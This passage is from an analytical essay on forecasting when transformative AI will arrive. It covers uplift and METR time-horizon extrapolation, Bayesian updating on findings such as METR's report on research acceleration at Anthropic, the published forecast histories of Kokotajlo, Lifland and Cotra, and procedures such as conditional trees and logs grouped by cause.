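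A simplified version of the uplift method uses three numbers. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and he thought that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

The five-month doubling time is partly a judgement. Taken at face value, surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling every two months. But the later survey came after the release of Mythos, which was well above the company's long-term trend, and correcting for that gave 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened the figure to five. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the Automated Coder would arrive six months sooner. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the value in the full model, would delay it by three to four months.

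In the full model, each forecaster gives a range for every input, and the model runs many simulations to produce a distribution of dates. The three methods overlap too much to be independent checks on one another.

AI Futures Project also tracks how fast events are moving relative to its *AI 2027* scenario. It compares each measure with the scenario's prediction, calculates the actual pace as a percentage of the scenario's, and stretches the remaining dates to match. An event 20 months into the scenario would take 31 months at 65% of the scenario's pace and 27 months at 75%. The group estimated the pace at 65% in February 2026 and raised its estimate to about 75% in July as more data arrived.

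A single figure for the pace hides a lot of variation. In February the aggregate was between 58% and 66% when averaged over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For the event at 20 months, using 58% instead of 84% shifts the expected date by more than ten months, even though both figures come from the same data. The group preferred the lower figures. Second Thoughts objected that even 65% was too high, because it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the measure of how much AI speeds up AI research was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's writers replied that the revenue of leading AI companies had since passed the prediction. Both points are fair, which suggests using the pace as a rough check on other methods.

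### When the choice of trend outweighs the data

A forecaster who extrapolates METR's trend has to choose a target and a growth rate. This table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and counts 2,000 working hours to a year:

| Horizon required | Doublings left | Date if one takes 3.6 months | Date if one takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One year of work | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
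| Three years of work | 7.8 | March 2029 | June 2031 |

METR's estimate of the doubling time before 2026 was seven months. Few people would now say it describes recent progress, though someone who expects a slowdown might use it for the years ahead. The dates span almost four years. By comparison, a new model 50% above the trend would move every date in the 3.6-month column by about two months if the forecaster took the whole gain at face value.

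The same thing happened in the AI Futures Project's April 2026 revision. Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one, which removed 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at the four-month doubling time he had just adopted. This change, based on his impression of a single model, moved his date about three times as far as the fast year did in the worked example.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the target. In early 2026, Redwood Research estimated that horizons were about 20 times longer on tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected them to be four times longer. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, horizons were a half to a third as long as on METR's. The longest horizons were therefore 40 to 60 times the shortest, and at METR's current growth rate, horizons take around 20 months to grow that much.

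Naam makes this criticism most forcefully. He calculates that, at 80% success, trend-based forecasts imply horizons 33 times longer than those OpenAI found in its own research work and 41 times longer than Google's. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly support him. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to those four percentages gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, but the horizon doubled about every five months. On this rough calculation, the trend overstates the level of real-world ability much more than its growth. Naam also disputes the growth, but he compares horizons at 80% success, and these percentages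 are too low to test that.

A measure of time horizon also becomes much noisier once a model passes nearly every task, because the estimate then depends on a handful of the longest ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do. A forecaster should allow for this added noise in the formula. If the noise in the worked example doubles from 0.8 to 1.6, the weight on the new result falls from 0.28 to 0.09. METR's November update added much longer tasks, which restores some precision but makes it harder to compare the new figures with the old ones.

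The time-horizon trend doesn't cover some abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If an Automated Coder mostly needs skills that a computer can check, the trend is a reasonable guide to when it will arrive. Transformative AI probably also needs skills that a computer can't check, so its forecast date should move by less than the trend does.

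### When the growth rate itself changes

A model with a fixed growth rate gives each new year less weight than the last, so its estimate adjusts slowly when the true rate changes. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example has seen five years of exactly 3.0 doublings each, and the true rate then rises to 6.0. The estimate is 3.35 after one year at the new rate, 3.63 after two, and 3.85 after three.

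Letting the rate drift fixes this but makes the estimate respond more to noise. If the forecaster assumes that the true rate typically changes by 0.5 doublings from one year to the next, the weight on each new reading settles at 0.46 and the estimate reaches 5.5 after three years. However, a chance reading of 3.6 moves the estimate to 3.28, compared with 3.07 in the fixed model.

AI progress has already changed speed at least once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted the following six months. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows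 only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate. The analysis appeared in April 2026, and the first reasoning models had come out in 2024.

Forecasters can react faster if they give some probability to a new regime before they see evidence of it. Suppose that after the five steady years the forecaster sees a 5% chance that growth has doubled to about 6.0. Under either regime, the next year's reading will typically miss its expected value by 0.85. A reading of 3.6 cuts the 5% to about 0.1%, because it fits the old rate far better. A reading of 5.0 raises it to 29%, and a reading of 6.0 raises it to 96%. The 96% assumes that measurement errors are never much larger than usual, so the forecaster should check the measurement before accepting that probability.

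A single finding should therefore override the trend when it is reliable, very improbable under the trend model, and much more likely under some other plausible account, not merely when it is impressive.

### The finding of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic is the best real example so far of an aggregate trend to update on. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, with access to results for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

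Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their previous forecasts, made less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive.

How far such a miss should reduce trust in a model depends heavily on the quality of the report. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster had put 80% on the model being right and 20% on an alternative that gave the speed-up a 30% chance. After the report, trust in the model falls to 35%. If there was also a 10% chance that METR would report such a figure when the true speed-up was smaller, trust falls only to 60%. The quality of the report is hard for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted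 most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Lifland and colleagues kept the model but discarded every simulation that didn't match the new estimate. This is a legitimate way to apply Bayes' rule, since the remaining simulations are consistent with the evidence. The filtered model gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, only three months away. But fewer than 4 in 100 of Kokotajlo's original simulations had reached the estimated speed-up, so the result depends on the model's most extreme runs. If the model was wrong about how research speeds up, those runs may match the finding for the wrong reasons. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later.

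The group compared this with several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All its forecasters then judged a date in 2027 likely. They also looked for what was wrong with the original model but reached no firm conclusion. The group was right to set aside the model's old dates, but the new ones don't deserve much confidence until it knows why the model failed.

The size of the update depends heavily on whether the finding reflects a faster trend or a single jump. If a milestone is ten doublings away at three doublings a year, a one-off gain of one doubling brings it four months closer, while doubling the growth rate brings it twenty months closer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos, but he thinks the unreleased models made that reading untenable.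 The case for a faster trend therefore rests on a few data points that the public can't examine.

Overriding one trend doesn't justify overriding all of them. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report is no evidence about TED-AI because it concerns how far AI can automate AI research. He says people with long timelines mostly doubt that automated researchers would quickly master everything else, since data from other fields may be slow to collect. The report doesn't address this doubt, but someone who holds it should still expect TED-AI somewhat earlier, because the research stage may finish sooner. They should not change their estimate of the gap between automated AI research and TED-AI.

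### Adjusting the model's output by hand

Few forecasters publish a model's output unchanged. The best evidence on whether their changes help comes from business. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts of product demand from four supply-chain companies. At each company, software produced a forecast and planners could then alter it, so the researchers could compare both versions with what customers bought.

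In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic about sales.

A likely explanation is that planners made large changes when they had information missing from the software, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when they were reacting to noise or felt they ought to contribute something. This is consistent with the success of forecasters who revised in small steps in the geopolitical tournament, because they were updating their own judgement as news came in, while the planners were altering a statistical forecast already based on most of the relevant data.

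The AI Futures Project's forecasters made both kinds of adjustment in August 2026. Kokotajlo changed his forecast by one month to reflect the comparison with *AI 2027*. Fildes and colleagues' evidence suggests leaving out this kind of change, though one month makes little difference in a forecast this uncertain.

Lifland and Halstead made larger changes, for reasons outside the model. Lifland moved his dates later because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. Halstead cut the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, and made a similar cut for 2030. He also set a minimum of six months between Automated Coder and TED-AI in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for delays that a simplified model would miss. These look more like the planners' useful adjustments, since each adds a consideration the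 model lacks.

Their direction is more questionable. Lifland had made the same sort of correction to the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. He said 2030, and in August 2026 he still thought his date looked better than the model's. Three months later he was forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If that forecast is right, the model's date was closer than his.

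Unknown mistakes can make a model too slow as well as too fast, and METR's finding suggests that the August model was too slow. Allowing for such mistakes should mostly widen the range of dates, and should move the median only if the forecaster has reason to think the mistakes lean one way. Fildes and colleagues could detect the planners' bias because sales figures came in every few weeks. Forecasters of transformative AI have no such record, so they can't yet tell whether their adjustments tend to make their forecasts too early or too late.

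## What published forecast histories show

A dated list of what AGI forecasters believed and why they changed their minds is the closest thing they have to a track record, but few people keep one. AI Futures Project published lists for Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland in January 2026, after several newspapers had misreported the group's forecasts, and its later updates extend both lists to November 2026.

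### Kokotajlo's medians since 2018

| Forecast made | Median for AGI | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | (starting point) |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | none |
| November 2020 | 2030 | none |
| August 2021 | 2029 | none |
| December 2022 | 2027 | none, though he joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | 2028 | an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
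| November 2025 | 2030 | events running slower than *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | none |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | faster progress in AI coding |
| November 2026 | 2027 | mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

The early dates are less reliable than they look. Lifland, who compiled the list, guessed the first two medians from probabilities that Kokotajlo had given for 2040 (30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020). The November 2020 figure was a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030, which could happen before AGI exists. Some of the twenty-year drop during 2020 may therefore come from a change in the question.

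The list gives no reason for any of the shortening from 2070 to 2027. GPT-3, released in mid-2020, is an obvious possible cause of part of it, but that is a guess. The first stated reasons date from 2025, when the dates started moving later. Kokotajlo attributed his move to 2028 mainly to an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would master a benchmark of research tasks and then added time for the gaps between that benchmark and real work. He said the argument probably convinced him because a slowdown in pretraining, the first main stage of a model's training, had already shaped his intuitions. If so, the argument gave him a reason for a change he was already inclined to make.

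The April date comes from the group's statement that both forecasters' medians for TED-AI, which the group now uses as its definition of AGI, had moved earlier by about a year and a half. For the last row, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, which returns him to the date he held from 2022 to early 2025.

### Lifland's medians since 2021

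| Forecast made | Median for AGI | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | (starting point) |
| July 2022 | 2050 | underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | forgotten; probably GPT-4 and Ajeya Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | forgotten; partly the people around him |
| December 2024 | 2032 | early results from a timelines model; a high benchmark score |
| April 2025 | 2031 | the finished versions of that model |
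| July 2025 | 2033 | corrections to the model; signs that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | (no real change) |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | faster progress in AI coding |

In November 2026 Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The group's forecasters gave probabilities of 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028, so some of their medians for AGI fall before 2028 and others fall later.

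Lifland's forecast date moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025. Two revisions account for 15 of those years, and he says he no longer remembers exactly why he made either. Nobody can now check whether he counted GPT-4 as evidence once or several times, or how much of the change came from other people's influence.

Among the reasons Lifland and Kokotajlo remember for their revisions, new findings are about as common as new models and arguments. Findings explain Lifland's revision of July 2022 and most of the changes both forecasters made in April and November 2026. Models and arguments were the main reasons from December 2024 to the end of 2025. A corrected error was a reason once, in July 2025, when the group fixed its timelines model. Other people's views played a part in the two revisions Lifland only half remembers and in Kokotajlo's conversation with Greenblatt, who had just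 moved his own dates later after GPT-5.

A new forecasting model shows forecasters that the evidence they already had implies something different from what they thought, without adding any facts about AI. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this kind of revision, because it assumes that people have already worked out everything their evidence implies. So a coherent forecaster can't be expected to have allowed for the revision in advance, and the rule doesn't indicate how large it should be. Lifland's move from 2031 to 2035 was largely of this kind, and within a year new findings had moved his forecast a long way back.

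### How the two forecasts moved together in 2026

The group's forecasts for the Automated Coder are easier to compare, because the milestone stayed the same all year:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both forecasts moved earlier at each update and stayed about two years apart. The forecasters share data, a model and many conversations, so their revisions are not independent evidence. The parallel movement suggests that they respond to news in much the same way and disagree about something that the news of 2026 didn't settle.

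Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree partly about whether the recent fast trend will last. In April, Lifland gave more weight to a partial return to the older trend, so his doubling time for time horizons was half a month longer than Kokotajlo's. AI Futures Project calculated that putting Lifland's figure into Kokotajlo's model would move Kokotajlo's date from June to October 2028, which explains only four months of the two-year gap between them.

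Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed much more about how late an Automated Coder might arrive than about how soon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the dates by which each forecaster saw a 10% and a 90% chance of one. Kokotajlo's 10% date was January 2027 and Lifland's was June 2027, five months later. Kokotajlo's 90% date was April 2030 and Lifland's was October 2070, about forty years later.

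METR's report on Anthropic then changed Lifland's forecast more than that of Kokotajlo, who had already given the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress as much as the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted it would five months later. In August they had judged that events overall were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Both can be true because the research speed-up is only one of many measures, although it had been one of the slowest at the start of the year.

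### Cotra's revision

In an influential 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used the human brain as a guide to estimate when developers could afford enough computing power to train a transformative model. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from roughly 15% to 35%. Lifland thinks her change of mind may have influenced his own.

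Some of the change came from faster progress than she had expected. Some came from requiring less of the AI, because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to set off the rest of the transformation. A reader who attributes the whole ten-year change to news about AI will therefore overestimate how much evidence that news provided.

Readers of Cotra's revision also disagreed about evidence they thought she had neglected. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had just shown that developers should train smaller models on more data. One commenter therefore expected human-level performance from models much smaller than the brain, which could mean transformative AI arrives sooner. Another pointed out that the median model in Cotra's report would need several times more text than the public internet seemed to hold, which could delay it.

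Cotra had joined METR by late 2026. She did not publish a new median in response to METR's report on Anthropic, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her as concluding that the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

### Whether the revisions followed opinion

In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines because he thought people working on AI and AI safety were biased towards them, or selected for believing in them. Three years later he moved his date closer to theirs, partly because he had spent a lot of time around these people. A sceptic could cite this as a clear example of someone treating opinion as evidence.

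These forecasters seem to influence one another. Lifland may have drawn on Cotra, and Kokotajlo drew on Lifland, Jurkovic and Greenblatt. In the comments on the April 2026 update, someone who appears to be Greenblatt first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then said that on reflection he was close to Lifland on both main milestones, although no new finding had arrived in between. If all these people announce earlier dates in the same year, an outsider should count that as much less than four or five separate judgements.

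AI Futures Project replies that informed opinion is evidence. If nobody at the AI companies believed they could build an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it would happen, so the fact that some do believe it must count slightly in favour. The argument is sound, but it supports only a small revision, because a field with thousands of researchers would probably contain some optimists even if the 2029 date were unrealistic.

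AI Futures Project also said in advance what would change its mind. When a reader asked in April, it named a clear upward bend in METR's trend, a solid series of measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers, and coding revenue approaching the combined income of all software engineers. By August it was using speed-up and revenue in its model, and its November revision rested on a measured acceleration. Because the group named this evidence beforehand, the later revision is much harder to explain as deference to friends. Both men also moved their dates back by about three years during 2025, but this is weaker evidence against deference because Greenblatt and others around them were moving the same way.

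Mowshowitz makes almost the opposite criticism, that November's revisions came months late. He notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a fast internal pace. In the technical document released with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

He has a point about those six weeks. The group's August forecast had treated a speed-up of 1.7 times by November as very unlikely, and a company estimate of 1.5 or more should already have moved it. But AI companies have commercial reasons to describe their progress as fast. If Anthropic had a 90% chance of publishing such an estimate when it was true and a 45% chance when it wasn't, the ratio is only 2. Outside investigators with access to unreleased models would be much less likely to report an acceleration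 that wasn't there, so their report justified a second and larger revision. (These probabilities are illustrative.)

### Crowds and panels

One reader of the Metaculus forecast history saw the predicted dates drop steeply in early 2022. If that drop is real, forecasters made most of their revision before ChatGPT was released. The median forecast was roughly 2033 in both 2023 and early 2026, though it may have moved in between.

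A forecast date can stay the same for three years even when forecasters are responding to new evidence. Someone who always thought AGI equally likely to arrive in any coming year, with a median ten years away, would have moved their date from 2033 to 2036 as three years passed without it. The Metaculus median did not change, so the evidence from those years must have moved it earlier by about as much as the passing time moved it later. The forecast date for "weakly general" AI, an easier milestone, did move later. It was about two years away in 2023 and still about two years away in December 2025, when it stood at October 2027.

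Forecasts in surveys of researchers have moved in larger jumps, such as the 13-year shift between Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys. Expert panels still give late dates for demanding milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's median for AGI is 2050, more than twenty years later than Kokotajlo's, but much of that gap reflects the institute's stricter definition, which includes a limit on cost and agreement among the panel that AGI exists.

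### After the mathematics results

AI researchers badly underestimated how soon AI would solve a major mathematics problem. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers. Their median forecast for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had also underestimated this progress, giving it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

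In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky argues that this result deserves more weight than earlier ones because people had been naming it as a warning sign for decades, so nobody could say that AI had merely happened to solve a famous problem that suited it.

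That answers the worry about selection, but a forecaster still has to decide how far to revise, and even an astonishing result can have a modest likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster had given a proof by the end of 2026 a 6% chance if transformative AI arrives by 2035 and a 3% chance if it doesn't. The ratio is 2, so an estimate of 30% rises to 46%. Someone who had already revised after September's result should move less, since a second great proof was by then more likely whether or not transformative AI arrives by 2035. Yudkowsky expects the methods to generalise to anything that can be tested, including improving AI. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI mostly needs skills that are hard to test will put the two probabilities closer together.

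At about this time, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. This multiplied his odds by nearly 1.9. The report mentions November's results in mathematics and physics as background but doesn't give Legg's reasons, and METR's findings also came out that month. The AI Futures Project published its revision ten days before the Riemann proof, so it can't have been responding to the proof.

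### The scored record on near-term questions

Forecasts about the next year or two do resolve, and recent ones have mostly been too slow. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results, including some he had made in August 2025 as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
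| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

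Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel on the first two questions, so typical forecasts underestimated it by even more. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd estimated that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

Forecasters have made similar errors for years. Lifland revised his forecast in 2022 after finding that he and others had badly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

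The five rows provide much less evidence than five independent errors would, though. Todd traces his errors largely to one uncertainty. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, and he often forecast halfway between that trend and the old one. Suppose a forecaster gave each of five questions a 25% chance of turning out as high as it did. If the questions were independent, missing all five would be a 1-in-1,024 event and would show that something was seriously wrong. If all five depended on whether the fast trend continued, it would be a 1-in-4 event, which often happens to good forecasters.

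Todd also found a mistake that forecasters can fix. He had assumed that benchmark scores rise by a steady number of points, but an early rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved after he corrected this and put more weight on the fast trend. In April, the AI Futures Project also had to decide how much to trust a fast trend. Extending Anthropic's revenue growth gave $100 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the group found it hard to imagine Anthropic pulling so far ahead of OpenAI with less computing power. By September, Anthropic's revenue was running at around $65 billion a year and still growing fast enough that the trend looked like a better guide than the group's doubts.

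Forecasts of AI's effects on society have a different record from forecasts of test scores, and they bear more directly on transformative AI. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he judges that they were right. The largest error in *AI 2027* was to expect the public to care about AI more than it does. A forecaster who expected transformative AI late because they thought benchmark scores would rise slowly should now move their date earlier, but one who expected slow adoption has seen little to contradict them. The near-term record also doesn't show that people with early dates are better forecasters. Epoch AI found almost no difference between them and people with late dates on its questions about 2025.

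The underestimates include revenue and the share of work done with AI, which come from real use, as well as benchmark results. Naam would say that the benchmarks themselves have misled people, because the AI companies' data on real work show much shorter time horizons. That view implies that underestimating a benchmark is hardly an error about AI, which is too strong given the underestimates of real use.

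### What the histories can prove

Median dates escape the movement test, so Kokotajlo's long trip from 2070 to 2027 to 2030 and back can't show whether he revises too much. The few probabilities for fixed dates in these histories are more informative, and they make the revisions look far less dramatic:

| Forecaster | Probability | Implied likelihood ratio | Change in median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2018 to early 2020 | 30% → 40% by 2040 | 1.6 | 20 years |
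| Lifland, 2021 to July 2022 | just over 10% → 20% by 2036 | about 2 | 10 years |
| Cotra, 2020 to 2022 | 15% → 35% by 2036 | 3.1 | 10 years |

The change that moved the median date the most was the smallest when measured as evidence. None of the three series would look suspicious in a movement test, and three series that respond to the same events are far too few for a pooled test.

Even when outcomes arrive, they will give only modest evidence about whose forecasts to trust. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, who debated him in November 2026 and whose median for full automation is 2040, gives about 20%. The result will favour Kokotajlo's forecast by at least 2.5 to 1 if the explosion happens, and Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't. In the second case, someone who began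 by trusting the two equally would, after a two-year wait, put a little over 60% on Erdil's forecast.

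## Working procedures that reduce the errors

Lifland no longer remembers exactly why his forecast moved fifteen years in two revisions. If he had written down his reasons, he could now check them for double counting. Forecasters can also say before seeing a result how it would change their forecast, make a fresh estimate at regular intervals, and ask someone else to judge the same evidence. No forecast of transformative AI has resolved yet, so evidence that these procedures help has to come from forecasts on other questions or from the mistakes the procedures expose.

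### Saying in advance what a result would change

Before seeing a result, forecasters can write down how each possible outcome would change their estimate. This makes it harder to decide afterward that the result was decisive, or that they had expected it all along. It also forces them to think about the failure that would lower the estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this most thoroughly. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that probability significantly and said what it would become. A conditional tree is a diagram of these answers that starts from today's estimate, branches at each event, and shows a revised estimate at the end of every branch.

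The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions and measured how much the answer to each would tell a forecaster. An event that would change the estimate enormously but almost certainly won't happen scores low. The measure amounts to the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

In the running example, the forecaster's 30% probability has an entropy of 0.881. The entropy would rise to 0.924 after a success on the research tasks and fall to 0.601 after a failure. The average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.858, so the test should remove about 2.6% of the uncertainty.

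Eight superforecasters rated a shortlist of the questions this way. The questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms, but even the most informative one, about AI systems stopping many people from voting, travelling or using their money, would remove only 3.6% of the uncertainty. The sample was also small, opinions varied widely, and one forecaster's strong view raised the scores of many of the top questions.

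Forecasters often made the mistake of giving answers that implied a warning event followed by extinction was more probable than extinction itself, and the survey prompted them to try again. Nobody knows yet whether forecasters revise as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking them again when the first questions resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast extinction with and without four of the events.

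A forecaster working alone doesn't need 24 interviews, but can't list every possible finding in advance. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) quotes the example of a doctor who could not set out beforehand everything that examining a patient might show. It is more practical to list broad outcomes, such as "faster than trend", "on trend" and "slower".

### What had to happen before early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Greenblatt asked what would have to happen before then. He took powerful AI to include full or nearly full automation of AI research, assumed it would arrive in March 2027, and worked backwards, mostly by compressing the *AI 2027* scenario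 to 60% of its length.

| Date | What Anthropic's prediction would require |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes day-long engineering tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Research engineering fully automated |
| February 2027 | AI research fully automated |

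Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6% and expected December 2026 to look like the table's first row. He described how he would respond to four versions of 2026. If the June milestones were met, he would raise his estimate to perhaps 15%. If 2026 went as he expected, he would shift his forecast to slightly later dates. He noted that expecting this shift didn't violate conservation of expected evidence, because it was balanced by a small chance of a large shift toward earlier dates.

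Because he published his numbers, a reader can check whether they are consistent. He gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026, and thought this would probably follow if the June milestones were met. So he can't have given those milestones more than about a 30% chance. At 30%, they account for 4.5 percentage points of his 6% estimate, and missing them should have cut it to about 2%. If he gave them only a 10% chance, missing them should have cut it only to 5%, which makes sense if he was mainly counting on a late breakthrough. He thought a breakthrough would probably be necessary, but he never said how missing the June milestones would change his estimate.

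Later evidence on the milestones was mixed. Kokotajlo's August estimate that AI made programmers twice as fast falls between the March and June rows. But in October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which is behind even the March row, though these are not quite the engineering tasks Greenblatt had in mind. Greenblatt had said that if progress fell between his own expectations and the table, he should move to earlier dates and Anthropic should probably move to later ones. This rule didn't specify how far he should move or what to do when indicators disagree.

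Written predictions help to locate errors. When Greenblatt shortened his timelines in early 2026, Redwood Research reported that one mistake was plain in predictions he had already published. He had greatly underestimated how much better AI would do on software tasks that are easy to check. Ajeya Cotra scored her forecasts for 2025 and found errors that she could not have found by forecasting only a date for AGI. According to her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

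### A log grouped by cause

A log of findings is meant to prevent double counting. Each entry records the date, the finding, and what produced it. The forecaster groups findings that share a cause, such as one training run or one report, and judges a single likelihood ratio for each group, given the groups already in the log. When another finding from the same cause arrives, the forecaster reconsiders that ratio instead of multiplying by a new one.

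The closest test of keeping a written summary and revising it after each finding used AI forecasters. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a program that searches the web and answers questions about politics, markets and other events. One version kept a short summary of its probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions, and revised it after every search. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the summary added 3 points to a score of about 70 with one Google model and 2 points with a smaller one. It made no clear difference with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

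Murphy also tried calculating the updates by formula. A language model rated how typical each batch of search results would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and the program added up the logarithms of the ratios between the two ratings. This overcounted the evidence because the batches overlapped. The best version gave each batch about a third of its calculated weight and scored 65.7 on 80 questions. The version that revised its summary by judgement scored 70.4 on the same evidence.

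This is good evidence for keeping written notes and against giving every finding its own ratio. Murphy didn't test ratios for groups with a common cause, and the ratings used a crude scale from 0 to 10. Still, an overall judgement beat a sum of ratios even when the sum was corrected for overlap, so a forecaster should use the log's result as a strong check on their judgement, not a replacement for it.

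### One quarter, worked twice

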